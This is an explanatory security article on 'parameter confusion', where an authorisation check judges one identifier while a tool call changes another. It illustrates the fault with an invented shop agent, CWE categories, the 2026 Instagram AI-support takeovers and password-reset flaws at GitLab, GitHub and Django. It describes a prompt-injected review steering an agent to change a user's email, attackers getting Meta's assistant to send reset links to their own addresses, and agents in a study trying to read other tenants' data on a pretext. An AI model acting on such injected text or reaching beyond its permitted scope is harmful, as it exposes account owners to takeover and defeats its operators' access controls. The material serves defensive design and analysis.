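# When authorisation checks one identifier and the action changes another

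## How a tool call is authorised and carried out

Authorisation is a computer system's decision whether to allow a particular request, such as a bank customer's request for a statement or a nurse's request to open a patient's file. The decision depends on who is asking and what the request would access or change, and software usually determines both from short identifiers such as a username, an account number or a file path. One record often has several identifiers, and the code that checks a request may use a different one from the code that carries it out. If the two identifiers lead to different records, a request can pass the check and still change something the person had no right to change. This fault occurs in ordinary web services and in AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which functions to run and with what values.

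The mismatch is easiest to see by comparison with a request that is handled correctly, as in this invented example. Maya, a customer of an online shop, has the username "maya" and the account number 4471. Another customer, Omar, owns account 4472. Maya asks the shop's support agent, a chat assistant built on a language model, to put her new email address on her account. The agent can make the change by calling the function `change_email(username, account_id, new_email)`.

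### From login to write

Maya first logs in. She types a password, the shop checks it against what it holds, and from then on the shop treats her as the user "maya". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose vocabulary is still in use, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting someone access to certain information. The login authenticates Maya, but the shop has not yet decided whether she may access account 4471.

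The shop opens a session so that Maya doesn't have to type her password with every click. It stores a record that links her browser to the user "maya" and gives the browser a secret token to send back with each later request. The shop identifies the caller (the authenticated person or program for whom a request is made) from this session, never from the conversation. If Maya typed "I am Omar" into the chat, the shop would still identify the caller as Maya.

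Then the model acts, in a limited sense. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the usual arrangement: the application shows the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, the surrounding program executes it, and the result goes back to the model, where it may shape the next step. The structured call is a tool call. Maya's looks like this, trimmed of version numbers and other housekeeping:

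```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "change_email",
    "arguments": {
      "username": "maya",
      "account_id": 4471,
      "new_email": "maya@new.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The model wrote all three arguments. It took the new address from Maya's message and the other two values from account details that the application had put in its context. The format doesn't mark where each value came from. The application takes Maya's identity from the session and sends it separately from these arguments.

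The next step is to validate the call against the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. Here the username and new address must be strings, the account number must be an integer, and all three must be present. A call with "my usual account" in place of the number fails validation, and the model can try again with a corrected value.

A call that passes schema validation is well formed, but it may not be permitted. Both 4471 and 4472 are valid integers, and the schema, which is the same for every customer, doesn't record who owns which account. Stricter types therefore can't distinguish Maya's account from Omar's. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a common way of connecting models to tools, lists input validation and access control as separate duties of the program that runs the tool. Some systems control access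 only by limiting which tools an agent can see. Surapani and colleagues count this among the recurring weaknesses, because the agent can still use the full power of every visible tool, whatever arguments it passes.

The shop runs an authorisation check to enforce its rule that customers may edit their own accounts. The check compares the username in the call with the user in the session, finds "maya" in both places and allows the call.

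The tool still has to find the record to change, so it searches the accounts table for account number 4471 and gets back one row. This step, which turns an identifier into one particular stored record, is called resolution. It is trivial with an account number, but with an email address or a display name it may involve ignoring capital letters or choosing between near matches. The tool then writes the new address into the row, the database saves it, and the agent tells Maya that the change is done.

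The result was correct because "maya" and 4471 belong to the same customer, but no step confirmed this. The check read the username and the write used the number, so the check would also have passed if the number had been Omar's.

### What a policy check takes in

In a small shop the check may be a single line of code. Larger systems often move it into a separate component, the policy decision point. The components that allow or refuse requests, called policy enforcement points, send it queries. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard format for these queries and the decisions returned. Each query must include a subject (the caller), an action (the operation) and a resource (the thing acted on), and may include context such as the time of day. The decision is either true or false, and if it is false, the request must not go forward. One sample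 query checks whether the user alice@example.com can read account 123.

Maya's request has the same form, with the user "maya" as subject, `change_email` as action and account 4471 as resource. Her name identifies the caller in the session, but the tool call also uses it to help select the account to change. These two uses are easy to confuse. When a customer edits her own details, both refer to the same person, but a member of the shop's staff could legitimately make the same call with "maya" in the arguments and somebody else's name in the session. A check that takes the caller's identity from the arguments therefore relies on the model's output, rather than the session, to determine who is logged in.

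The documentation of Cedar, an open-source language for writing such policies, summarises authorisation as a question: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" A principal is an entity that can hold permissions, here Maya. According to the documentation, the application must gather every relevant fact about the principal and the resource and send them with the question. If the rule depends on who owns account 4471, the application has to supply the owner.

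That duty is important because the policy engine evaluates only a description of the request and does not monitor the database or the call's execution. Its decision applies only to the resource in that description. If the description names account 4471, a flawless policy engine makes the correct decision for account 4471, but that decision does not cover any other row the tool might change.

### The tool server, MCP and the gateway

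The tool server is the program that receives tool calls and carries them out. It usually has its own credentials, such as a database login that can edit any customer's row, because it serves all customers. This gives it far wider access than Maya has, so something must limit each call to what she is allowed to do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call tools on such servers. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and by May 2026 an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), described it as the de facto standard. The protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host. The host creates one client for each server it connects to. The client asks the server for its list of tools, the host passes the definitions to the model, and the model's calls go back through the host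 and client to the server.

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Where an implementation supports it over the web, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send an access token with every request and the server to confirm that the token was issued for that server. The server returns error code 401 if the token is missing or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but has too little permission. These permissions are called scopes and are written as labels such as `files:read`. A server may use a call's arguments to work out which scopes it needs, but a scope that lets its holder edit customer accounts does not specify whose accounts, so the server's developer must handle that restriction.

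MCP does not keep track of Maya's login either; her session belongs to the shop. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July 2026 revision retired protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent and carries its own version and client details. The older design was little different. According to the NSA's sheet, written before the revision, the protocol let implementers decide whether to tie a session to an identity, and many implementations had no authentication.

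The *Tools* specification gives non-binding advice on identifiers, using a shopping basket as its example. One call creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model passes in later calls to add goods. For servers that authenticate their callers, Model Context Protocol describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability" and recommends checking the caller's right to it on every call. Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that is itself proof of the right to use the object it names. Account number 4471 is not a capability. Maya and the model both have it, and Omar could guess it from his own, so knowing it should not be enough to gain access to the account.

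A shop with several tool servers may not want to rely on each one to check authorisation correctly, so it can put a gateway between the agent and the servers to allow or refuse each call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that it could intercept traffic between agents and tools and evaluate each request against written policies. It refuses requests by default, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. The check is made outside the agent because a prompt can't reliably enforce it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* points out that clever phrasing can manipulate instructions given to a model, and recommends a deterministic check before the tool runs, however the agent arrived at the call.

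According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, this gateway's check treats each tool as an action, but the resource in every policy must be the gateway itself. The tool's arguments are passed as context. In the check on Maya's call, account 4471 would therefore be part of the context rather than the resource, and it would affect the decision only if someone had written a policy condition about it.

If Maya's access token carried her account number, a condition could require the number in the call to match it, but someone has to think of adding that condition. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is a policy for a refund tool. It checks that the caller is a user named John and that the amount is within a limit, but not whose purchase he is refunding. That may be what the business wants for a trusted clerk. If the same pattern were copied to a tool that customers reach through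 a chat assistant, the policy would not check the target of the call.

A gateway is one of six places where a check can be made, according to a survey by Surapani and colleagues. The places range from a filter next to the model to the service that owns the data. The survey reports that checks close to the model have access to the user's request but are easier to bypass, while those close to the data are hard to avoid but often receive only the calling program's credential, with no information about the person behind it.

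### Complete mediation

All these checks serve complete mediation, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in 1975: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured a wall around each object that needs separate protection, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard has to know who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove who they are.

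It follows, by their account, that the system must have a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, as the shop does with the login and the session, and that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. If the shop checks Maya's permission at nine o'clock and freezes her account at ten, it should not use the earlier result to allow her change at eleven.

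Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by requiring a decision for each tool call, instead of giving the agent a broad credential when it starts up. They add that a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which another component must decide whether to authorise. Better training reduces the number of improper proposals, they grant, but it only makes good behaviour more likely, and the principle requires a check on every call.

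Most of the 1975 paper concerns programs that read and write memory directly. For indirect access, as when a program requests a figure from a database, Saltzer and Schroeder describe a protected subsystem, which bundles data with the only programs that can touch it. All other access must go through fixed entry points. The shop's tool server is similar. Maya and the model can reach the accounts table only through functions such as `change_email`, so a check meant to protect the row must run inside that function or before the call reaches it.

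The principle also requires a check on "every object". The shop could check every tool call and still fall short of this if it checked one account and then changed another account's row.

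## What counts as parameter confusion

Suppose that Maya asks for the same change of address, but this time the model puts Omar's account number in the call:

```json
"arguments": {
  "username": "maya",
  "account_id": 4472,
  "new_email": "maya@new.example"
}
```

The call passes schema validation as before and passes the authorisation check, which reads only the username. The tool then looks up account 4472 and writes Maya's new address into Omar's row. The agent tells Maya that the change is done, but her own account still has the old address. From then on, the shop sends Omar's order confirmations to her.

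The wrong number may be an accident, for example if the model copied it from the wrong line of a list, or Maya may have supplied it on purpose. Either way, the shop's log would look normal, with an authenticated customer, a completed check and a decision to allow. This fault can be described as parameter confusion, though that is not a standard category.

### The definition

For a request q, let c(q) be the resource that the authorisation check judges, and let e(q) be the resource that the tool changes. Parameter confusion occurs when all of these conditions hold:

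- the caller is authorised for c(q);
- c(q) ≠ e(q);
- the caller is not authorised for e(q).

In the failing call, the checked identifier is the username "maya", which belongs to account 4471, so c(q) is account 4471. The executed identifier is the number 4472, so e(q) is Omar's account. The definition compares the stored records that the identifiers resolve to, not the text of the identifiers. For example, "maya" and 4471 are different text but resolve to the same account. A single file path can also resolve to two different files if someone replaces the file between the check and the write.

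"Authorised" refers to the rights that the shop's rules give the caller, whether or not the check works them out correctly. Suppose that Maya also owns a second account, 4473. The possible combinations are then:

| Account checked, c(q) | Account changed, e(q) | May Maya edit the checked account? | May Maya edit the changed account? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 (Maya's) | 4471 (Maya's) | Yes | Yes | Correct change |
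| 4471 (Maya's) | 4473 (Maya's) | Yes | Yes | Harmless mismatch |
| 4471 (Maya's) | 4472 (Omar's) | Yes | No | Parameter confusion |
| 4472 (Omar's) | 4471 (Maya's) | No | Yes | A working check refuses a change that Maya was entitled to make |
| 4472 (Omar's) | 4472 (Omar's) | No | No | A working check refuses the call |

If Maya has no right to the checked account, a working check refuses the call and nothing changes. If the check lets the call through anyway, its result for that account is wrong, and that needs a different repair. In the harmless mismatch, the tool changed an account that the shop had not checked, but Maya had the right to change it. The mismatch is still worth fixing, because the same code would have accepted 4472. The definition applies to single requests, and a tool is vulnerable if it can accept any request that meets all the conditions.

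Requiring c(q) and e(q) to differ excludes cases where the check concerns the right object but is too weak for the operation. For example, Maya may have the right to view her loyalty balance but not to edit it, and a check on viewing could wrongly let an edit through. That check concerns the accessed object, as *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires of any valid check. The requirement would be redundant if permission depended only on the caller and the resource, because nobody could then be both authorised and unauthorised for the same account. It is needed because permission also depends on the operation and the time.

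### Related faults and the official categories

Small changes to the example produce several other faults that can do similar damage. Most are defined in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software mistakes published by MITRE, a US non-profit.

If the shop's developer forgot the check, the tool would accept 4472 from any logged-in user. With no check there is no c(q), so the definition doesn't apply. MITRE's *CWE-862*, "Missing Authorization", covers this case.

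A check can also examine the right account for the wrong person. Suppose the call contains the username "omar" and the number 4472, and the check tests whether Omar owns account 4472. He does, so the check passes, even though the logged-in user is Maya. Here c(q) and e(q) are both Omar's account, and the mistake was taking the caller's identity from the arguments. This belongs under MITRE's *CWE-863*, "Incorrect Authorization", which covers software that performs a check wrongly. MITRE's example is a medical records program that reads the viewer's role from a cookie, which the viewer can edit. Parameter confusion also belongs under CWE-863, since the shop performed a check, but the category is so broad that MITRE advises people to look for a more specific entry beneath it.

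A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norman Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that overwrote a billing file for a user who wasn't allowed to change it. In the shop's case, suppose a separate accounts service receives the request to change account 4472 and can identify only the support agent's server as its source. The service checks whether that server may edit account 4472, and the check passes because the server handles every customer. The check and the write concern the same account, but the request no longer identifies Maya. MITRE's *CWE-441* describes the weakness similarly, as a product forwarding a request without preserving its original source and so appearing to be the source itself.

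The failing call fits that definition poorly, because the shop correctly identified Maya as the caller throughout. It does involve a confused deputy in a looser sense, since the tool server used its own database login to do something Maya could not. But that sense is too broad to help a developer much in locating the mistake. MITRE notes that one could argue it covers most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) uses the term for agent frameworks that accept well-formed but unauthorised values, such as another customer's account.

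In a race between check and use, something changes between the two. For example, Maya's call names her own account and passes the check, but a fraud investigator freezes the account just before the tool writes to it. The check and the write involve the same account, but the permission is out of date. MITRE's *CWE-367* covers any change in a resource's state that invalidates an earlier check. Some of these races are also parameter confusion. If a privileged program checks a file by name and someone substitutes a link to another file before the program opens it, c(q) and e(q) are different files. The failing call would go wrong even if nothing else were happening on the system.

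Prompt injection is the planting of text in material that a language model reads, with the aim of steering the model. It can cause a bad tool call. Suppose Maya asks the agent to summarise reviews of a kettle, and one review contains an instruction to replace her email address with a stranger's. The agent calls `change_email` with "maya", 4471 and the stranger's address. Maya may lose her account, but this isn't parameter confusion, because the check and the write agree on the target and she has the right to edit it. An injected instruction could also trigger the fault by putting 4472 in the call, as could an ordinary copying error. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) similarly separates text that induces an action from the authority to carry it out, and places the violation at the point where an unauthorised call reaches the program that executes it. The paper argues that banning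 outside text from influencing calls would be impractical, because legitimate calls often need values that the agent can find only while it works.

The closest specific category for parameter confusion is MITRE's *CWE-639*, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", a subcategory of CWE-863. It covers systems that fail to stop one user from reaching another's record by changing the key that identifies it. At least one published mismatch is classified as CWE-639, in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's vulnerability record *Authorization bypass via path binding override in elixir-grpc/grpc HTTP transcoding* (2026).

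*CVE-2026-53911 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a case much like the shop's. In versions of the web application Cerebrate before 1.37, the route of an edit request identified one record, but if the request also contained the key of another record, the save operation updated that other record. If the application checked permission for the record in the route, a user with rights only to that record could cause the fault defined above.

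CWE-639 is wider than parameter confusion because it includes cases with no authorisation check. Its main example is a program that lists only a customer's own invoices but will fetch any invoice number it receives without checking ownership. The entry for missing authorisation has a nearly identical example, in which a bulletin board displays any private message to any logged-in user. A developer therefore can't tell from a CWE-639 label whether a check existed. The category is narrower in another way, because its definition involves someone modifying a key. A tool that searches for the closest match to a display name could change the wrong account without any tampering.

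### Hard cases

Many systems check a folder and let the files inside inherit its permissions. Suppose Maya is allowed to edit her folder of warranty documents, and a tool checks the folder before replacing one of the files. The folder and the file are different resources, so c(q) ≠ e(q), but the mismatch is harmless because Maya inherits the right to edit the file. This reasoning fails if the file is in someone else's folder or has a stricter rule of its own.

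A tool that receives the folder and the file as separate identifiers must therefore confirm that they belong together. GCVE's *CWE-639*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a June 2026 advisory for the PraisonAI platform, whose web addresses contained both a workspace and a project. The software accepted any project identifier without checking that the workspace owned it. Permissions that cover the child resource directly can close such a gap. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, describes resources as paths through a hierarchy, so one permission can cover every file named report.txt in any immediate subdirectory of a home directory.

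For a batch request, c(q) and e(q) become sets, C(q) and E(q). *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) similarly models each web request as referring to zero, one or several objects. Parameter confusion occurs when C(q) is not empty, the caller is authorised for everything in it, and E(q) contains a resource outside C(q) that the caller has no right to change.

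If a tool checks the first of ten account numbers and updates all ten, C(q) has one member and E(q) has ten. The fault occurs if even one of the other nine accounts belongs to Omar. This counts as parameter confusion because the log would show one successful check for the whole request, which a reviewer could easily take to cover all ten accounts, though it would also be reasonable to call it nine missing checks. A safe tool ensures that every member of E(q) is also in C(q). *AC4A* has a comparable rule, under which the system allows an access only if the permissions the agent holds cover all those the access needs.

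A transfer takes credit from one account and adds it to another. Suppose Maya sends store credit from account 4471 to Omar's account, 4472, and the shop checks only that she may spend from 4471. If any customer may give credit to any other, she is authorised to add to Omar's balance and there is no fault, even though she may not spend from it. If the shop allows gifts only within a household and Omar lives elsewhere, the transfer is parameter confusion because the shop didn't check the destination. The definition has to be applied to each account together with the operation on it, since permission to add credit to an account is different from permission to spend from it.

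A developer therefore can't find the targets of a call just by looking for an argument called `account_id`. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority-bearing" for any argument whose value helps determine who or what a call affects, or whose authority the call runs under. Examples include the recipient of an email and the path of a file to be written. When the researchers tried to infer these roles automatically for 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, their method missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. That is a good reason for developers to declare the roles when they write the tool.

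An administrator who may edit every account always has a right to e(q). If a clerk with such rights asks the agent to update Maya's account and the tool changes Omar's, the definition classes the result as a harmless mismatch. The call is still a mistake, but no authorisation rule forbids it. The classification depends on how the shop grants rights. If its rules let staff edit only the account named in an open support ticket, the clerk has no right to Omar's account while working on Maya's ticket, and the same call is parameter confusion.

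An agent with wide rights can read data outside its proper scope even when the check and the tool use the same identifier. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a service shared by several tenants (separate customers, such as individual hotels). In 41 trials that gave the agent a plausible pretext for reading data outside its proper scope, the agents tried to do so 26 times. All 26 times, the service correctly validated the requested tenant against the caller's rights and returned the data. This was not parameter confusion, because the check and the read concerned the same tenant. Baig and colleagues propose taking the choice of tenant away from the model.

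### Whether this is only broken object-level authorisation

A security engineer could object that this fault already has a name, broken object-level authorisation. *AuthProbe* (2026) gives the definition used by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common web security risks: a service uses an identifier supplied by the client without first confirming that the logged-in caller has a right to the object it identifies. The shop's tool received 4472 and acted on it, and the shop never checked that Maya was entitled to that account.

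The objection is largely right about classification. Most parameter confusion is a special case of broken object-level authorisation, although the boundaries of the wider term are unsettled. People often use that term interchangeably with "insecure direct object reference", but MITRE suspects that insecure direct object reference is only a part of broken object-level authorisation and says the relationship needs more research.

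The narrower name is useful because a check exists and passes, which makes the fault harder to find. A tester might log in as Maya and replace both identifiers in her call with Omar's. The check would compare "omar" with the session and refuse the call, so the tool would appear safe. The fault shows up only when the two identifiers differ. MITRE notes that automated testing of a running system may find many or all of the interfaces that require no authorisation. For incorrect authorisation, it says that such testing may not find interfaces that have checks, even weak ones, and that source code analysis tools may be unable to determine whether a custom check is sound.

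The repair also differs. Adding a check fixes a missing one, but a developer who receives a report of missing authorisation in `change_email` will find a check already there, and may close the report or add a second check on the username. MITRE recommends ensuring, for every data access, that the user has sufficient privilege for "the record that is being requested". This would prevent the fault if the shop applied it to the row about to change. In the failing call, however, the check used Maya's record as the requested one, while the tool used Omar's, so another check helps only if it examines the record that the tool will write.

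## Account recovery that proves control of one thing and resets another

Suppose Omar forgets his password. He can't log in, so the shop has no session from which to identify him, and the person asking for help could be anyone. Most websites deal with this by emailing a link to an address the customer gave them earlier. Whoever opens the link can choose a new password.

In a sound version, Omar types his username into a reset form. The shop finds account 4472, reads the email address stored in that row, and sends that address a link containing a single-use secret that can change only account 4472's password. The shop has no direct proof that the person who opens the link is Omar, but it has good reason to trust them because Omar put that address on the account. Without that stored record, access to a mailbox would not be evidence of a right to the account.

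A recovery request therefore involves an account and a delivery address, and it is dangerous for the shop to take both from the person asking. Suppose a stranger enters "omar" and his own email address. The shop sends a six-digit code to that address, the stranger types it back, and the shop lets him set a new password for Omar's account, 4472. The code proved that the stranger controls the mailbox, but nothing in the shop's data connected that mailbox to Omar's account.

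The definition of parameter confusion has to be stretched a little to cover account recovery. The caller has normally logged in, but here they prove control of a mailbox instead. The checked identifier is the address that receives the code or link, and the executed identifier is whatever value selects the account. So c(q) is a mailbox and e(q) is an account, and the two always differ, as a folder differs from a file inside it. This is harmless if the account's stored data already listed that mailbox. Otherwise, the requester has shown no right to the account.

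### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending an AI support assistant to all Instagram and Facebook accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the assistant would be able to reset passwords. By the end of May, strangers had used AI-assisted support to take over Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. Meta explained the failure in letters to state attorneys general, including its *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska on 5 June.

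The letter concerns "High Touch Support", an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. They could ask it to email them a password reset link. Meta said that the system didn't properly verify whether the address a person supplied matched the one on the account. If they didn't match, the system should have rejected the request, but it sent the link to the supplied address. The recipient could then choose a new password.

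The recipient couldn't log in if the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta said the intruders got into only the accounts where it was off. Two-factor authentication limited the damage but didn't correct the mistake, because a stranger could still receive the link and change the password.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. It lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reported "at least" 20,225, but Meta's explanation of its count suggests the true number may be lower. Meta counted users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised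 party had probably entered. It called the Nebraska figure of 37 an "upper bound" because the owners themselves may have entered some of those accounts. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same reservation to the national total.

The total of 20,225 is therefore best read as an upper limit on takeovers. The number of people who had trouble with their passwords may be higher, because Meta's count leaves out the accounts with two-factor authentication that were targeted. The attackers aimed password resets at those accounts too, according to a 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).

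Meta switched the tool off on the day it identified the attacks. It also cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty path had generated, because a link already in a stranger's inbox might otherwise have kept working. Meta put the potentially affected accounts behind a compulsory security check and told their owners to reset their passwords. It promised not to relaunch the tool until Instagram's recovery entry point verified email addresses against existing account information before starting any reset. It also began a review of similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

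The intruders could have reached private messages, dates of birth and connected accounts, though Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, they had accessed. According to Maine's listing, Meta notified users on 19 June.

### What reporters saw in the attackers' videos

Press reports describe a slightly different sequence, based on videos that attackers and security researchers shared on Telegram. In the video that 404 Media described, someone gives the assistant a username and a new email address, asks it to link the two, and promises to send it the code. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the assistant then sent a one-time code to the new address, and that this code allowed a password reset. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, quoted a press account of the step in between, in which the person typed the code back into the chat and a password reset button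 appeared.

Meta's letter mentions a reset link but no code. Perhaps the attackers had more than one route, or perhaps Meta condensed the steps. In both the letter and the videos, the system accepted an address with no earlier connection to the account. In the videos, the returned code showed that the person in the chat could read the new mailbox, and the system treated this as proof of a right to the account. The system therefore checked one identifier, the new address, and acted on another, the username.

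The videos also don't show whether the system saved the new address to the account before it allowed the reset. The hackers told 404 Media that they had asked the assistant to change the account's address. If it did, comparing the supplied address with the stored one afterwards would have been useless, because the stranger had provided both. The comparison has to use an address that was on the account before the recovery attempt began, and adding a new address needs separate proof.

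Reports disagree on two smaller points. In *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. This is probably a mistake, since Meta said that intruders could log in only to accounts that didn't use it, and the hackers who released the video told their followers much the same, according to Krebs on Security. Tangermann may have mistaken the emailed code for a second factor. He also reported that the vulnerability was several months old, according to Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media, which is hard to reconcile with a breach that began on 17 April.

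### Whether the chatbot was to blame

In its letter, Meta says the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributes the failure to a bug in "a separate code path". Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, disagrees. He expects that Meta has blocked this tactic but thinks many others "cannot be blocked as a class", and concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, blames the design in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026). He objects that Meta connected a support bot to its account recovery system and let the bot skip through the entire process.

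The immediate cause is fairly clear, since Meta has admitted that its software failed to check that two addresses matched. A working check would have stopped the link however persuasive the request was. The attackers don't seem to have needed much persuasion. The request in the video was plain, and Willison doubts that it qualifies as prompt injection.

This makes the incident weak evidence for Schneier's conclusion, though he may be right for other reasons. He is mainly concerned about the tactics that remain after this repair. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that support bots can be tricked just as human support staff can, and that more attacks of this kind are likely. The missing address comparison isn't evidence for or against that forecast.

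Meta's claim that the tool worked properly holds only if "the tool" means the conversational part alone. The same letter describes disabling the assistant as removing the vulnerable code path from production, so people could evidently reach the bug through the assistant. Willison's criticism holds under either meaning of "the tool", because an assistant that could not start a reset could not have exposed the bug to anyone who opened a chat. His criticism explains how the bug became so easy to use, but not why the comparison failed.

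Meta doesn't specify in its letter what the separate code path was meant to do. The developers may have written a comparison that malfunctioned, in which case this was an ordinary software bug. Or they may have expected the model to notice that an address was unfamiliar, which would mean Meta had relied on a language model to enforce an access rule. Schneier's objection would then apply directly. We would need the source code or a record of the assistant's tool calls to know which happened.

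The same kind of failure can happen without a chatbot. Password reset forms at GitLab, GitHub and Django had already sent links to the wrong people.

### GitLab and the list of addresses

Programmers use GitLab to store and review code. A proposal on its public tracker, *Allow password reset email to be sent to any verified email address*, suggested sending the reset email to whichever verified address the user asked for, to help people who had several addresses on one account. The resulting change, *Support password reset from any verified email*, sent the email to whatever address a person typed into the form, if it was verified.

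The condition was sensible, but the code enforced it on the wrong value. Y4tacker (2024), in *浅析Gitlab未授权密码重置(CVE-2023-7028)*, compared the code before and after the repair. The function that looked up the account accepted a list of addresses as readily as a single one, and it found a user if any address on the list belonged to that user. The program then passed the submitted value, which could be the whole list, to the part that sent the email. With simpler names, the change looks like this:

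```
# before the repair
user = find_user_with_any_of(submitted)
send_reset_link(user, to: submitted)

# after the repair
record = find_confirmed_address(as_text(submitted))
send_reset_link(record.user, to: record.address)
```

A request could therefore contain both the account owner's address and a stranger's. GitLab used the owner's address to select the account, which makes it the executed identifier. GitLab also sent a working link to the stranger's address, so it accepted proof from a mailbox it had never connected to the account. asterion04 (2023) reported the fault to GitLab that December in *Account Takeover via Password Reset without user interactions*, after finding that the same link arrived at both addresses.

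The final line of the repair, which sends the link to the stored address, is arguably more important than Y4tacker suggests. Y4tacker considers the conversion to a single piece of text the notable change and the others less important. The conversion blocks one kind of malformed request, but using the stored address stops the requester from choosing where the link goes. Even if a list had got through the lookup, the new code would have sent the link to the address in the record it found, which belongs to the user whose password is about to change.

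GitLab (2024) announced the repair on 11 January 2024 and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw first appeared in version 16.1.0, which GitLab dated to May 2023. As at Instagram, two-factor authentication prevented a takeover but not the reset. GitLab stopped accepting several addresses in one request and added tests of the whole reset process. One set, in *passwords_controller_spec.rb*, checks that a request matching a user's confirmed primary address produces exactly one email, sent only to that address.

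GitLab said in January that it had detected no abuse of the flaw on platforms it ran itself, but many organisations run their own copies. GCVE's *CVE-2023-7028* shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA later added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, with a deadline of 22 May 2024 for applying the fix.

### GitHub and Django: two addresses that look the same to a database

The other two cases involved a single address in each request. Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character in the world's writing systems, includes different letters that become identical when software converts them. For example, the Turkish dotless "ı" and the ordinary "i" both become "I" in capitals. Many websites convert addresses in a similar way before searching for an account, so that a stray capital letter doesn't prevent a match, but this can also make them treat two different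 mailboxes as one.

GitHub, another platform for storing code, had this problem in its password reset form. Gracey's *Hacking GitHub's Auth with Unicode's Turkish Dotless 'I'* describes how he found that GitHub compared a converted form of the typed address with the address on file and, if they matched, sent the reset link to the address as typed. Suppose an account belongs to mike@example.org and someone else owns the same address spelled with a dotless "ı". A reset request from the second address would select Mike's account but send his reset link to the other person's mailbox. The converted address was the executed identifier because it selected the account, while the address as typed determined which mailbox the requester had to control as proof.

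According to GitHub, the attack worked only if the attacker's email provider allowed such characters before the @ sign and the attacker could claim the matching address there. GitHub's outgoing mail server did not allow them after the @ sign, so an attacker couldn't impersonate a large provider's users by registering a lookalike of its domain. CNCF's *GitHub delivered password resets to wrong addresses*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain incidents, found that neither GitHub nor the person who reported the fault mentioned any real attacks.

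Eriksen's *Hacking Unicode Like a Boss* dates the public disclosure to 28 November 2019. Django, a widely used Python web framework, had a similar flaw in its standard password reset form. Simon Charette read about the GitHub case and alerted Django's security team. Django released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2019-19844, without its usual week of advance notice because the attack method was already public.

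Django ignored capitalisation when searching for accounts and sent the reset link to the address submitted in the form. Someone who knew a customer's address could construct a different one that the database would treat as equal. The identifiers had the same roles as at GitHub, but the conversion could happen inside the database, under its own rules for comparing text. A developer reading the Python code might therefore see a single address variable used throughout and not realise that it stood for two mailboxes.

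After the database returns possible matches, Django now compares the addresses again in Python, using a procedure that the Unicode standard's security guidance recommends. It also sends the email to the address retrieved from the database instead of the one in the form. Eriksen recommends fixing both causes, because there may be other, undiscovered ways to exploit text encoding.

For that reason, sending the reset link to the stored address is an especially useful fix. It works even when the address comparison is wrong, whereas a stricter comparison works only if developers have anticipated every conversion that could make two addresses equal. If a lookalike address matches Mike's account, the link still goes to Mike, who can ignore the unrequested email.

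GitHub described its repair as checking that the address in the database matches the address that started the reset, whereas Gracey summarises it as sending only to the original address. If the match has to be exact, both methods prevent the attack, but an exact comparison would also reject an honest customer who types "Mike" instead of "mike". A system that looks him up loosely and sends the reset email to the stored address can still help him.

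Faults of this kind continue to appear. GitLab's *GHSA-7rqj-j65f-68wh* (July 2026), an advisory for the sign-in library Auth.js, describes a check for a single @ sign that runs before any character conversion. Mail software may later convert another character into a second @ sign and deliver the sign-in link to a different recipient.

### When the stored address is not enough

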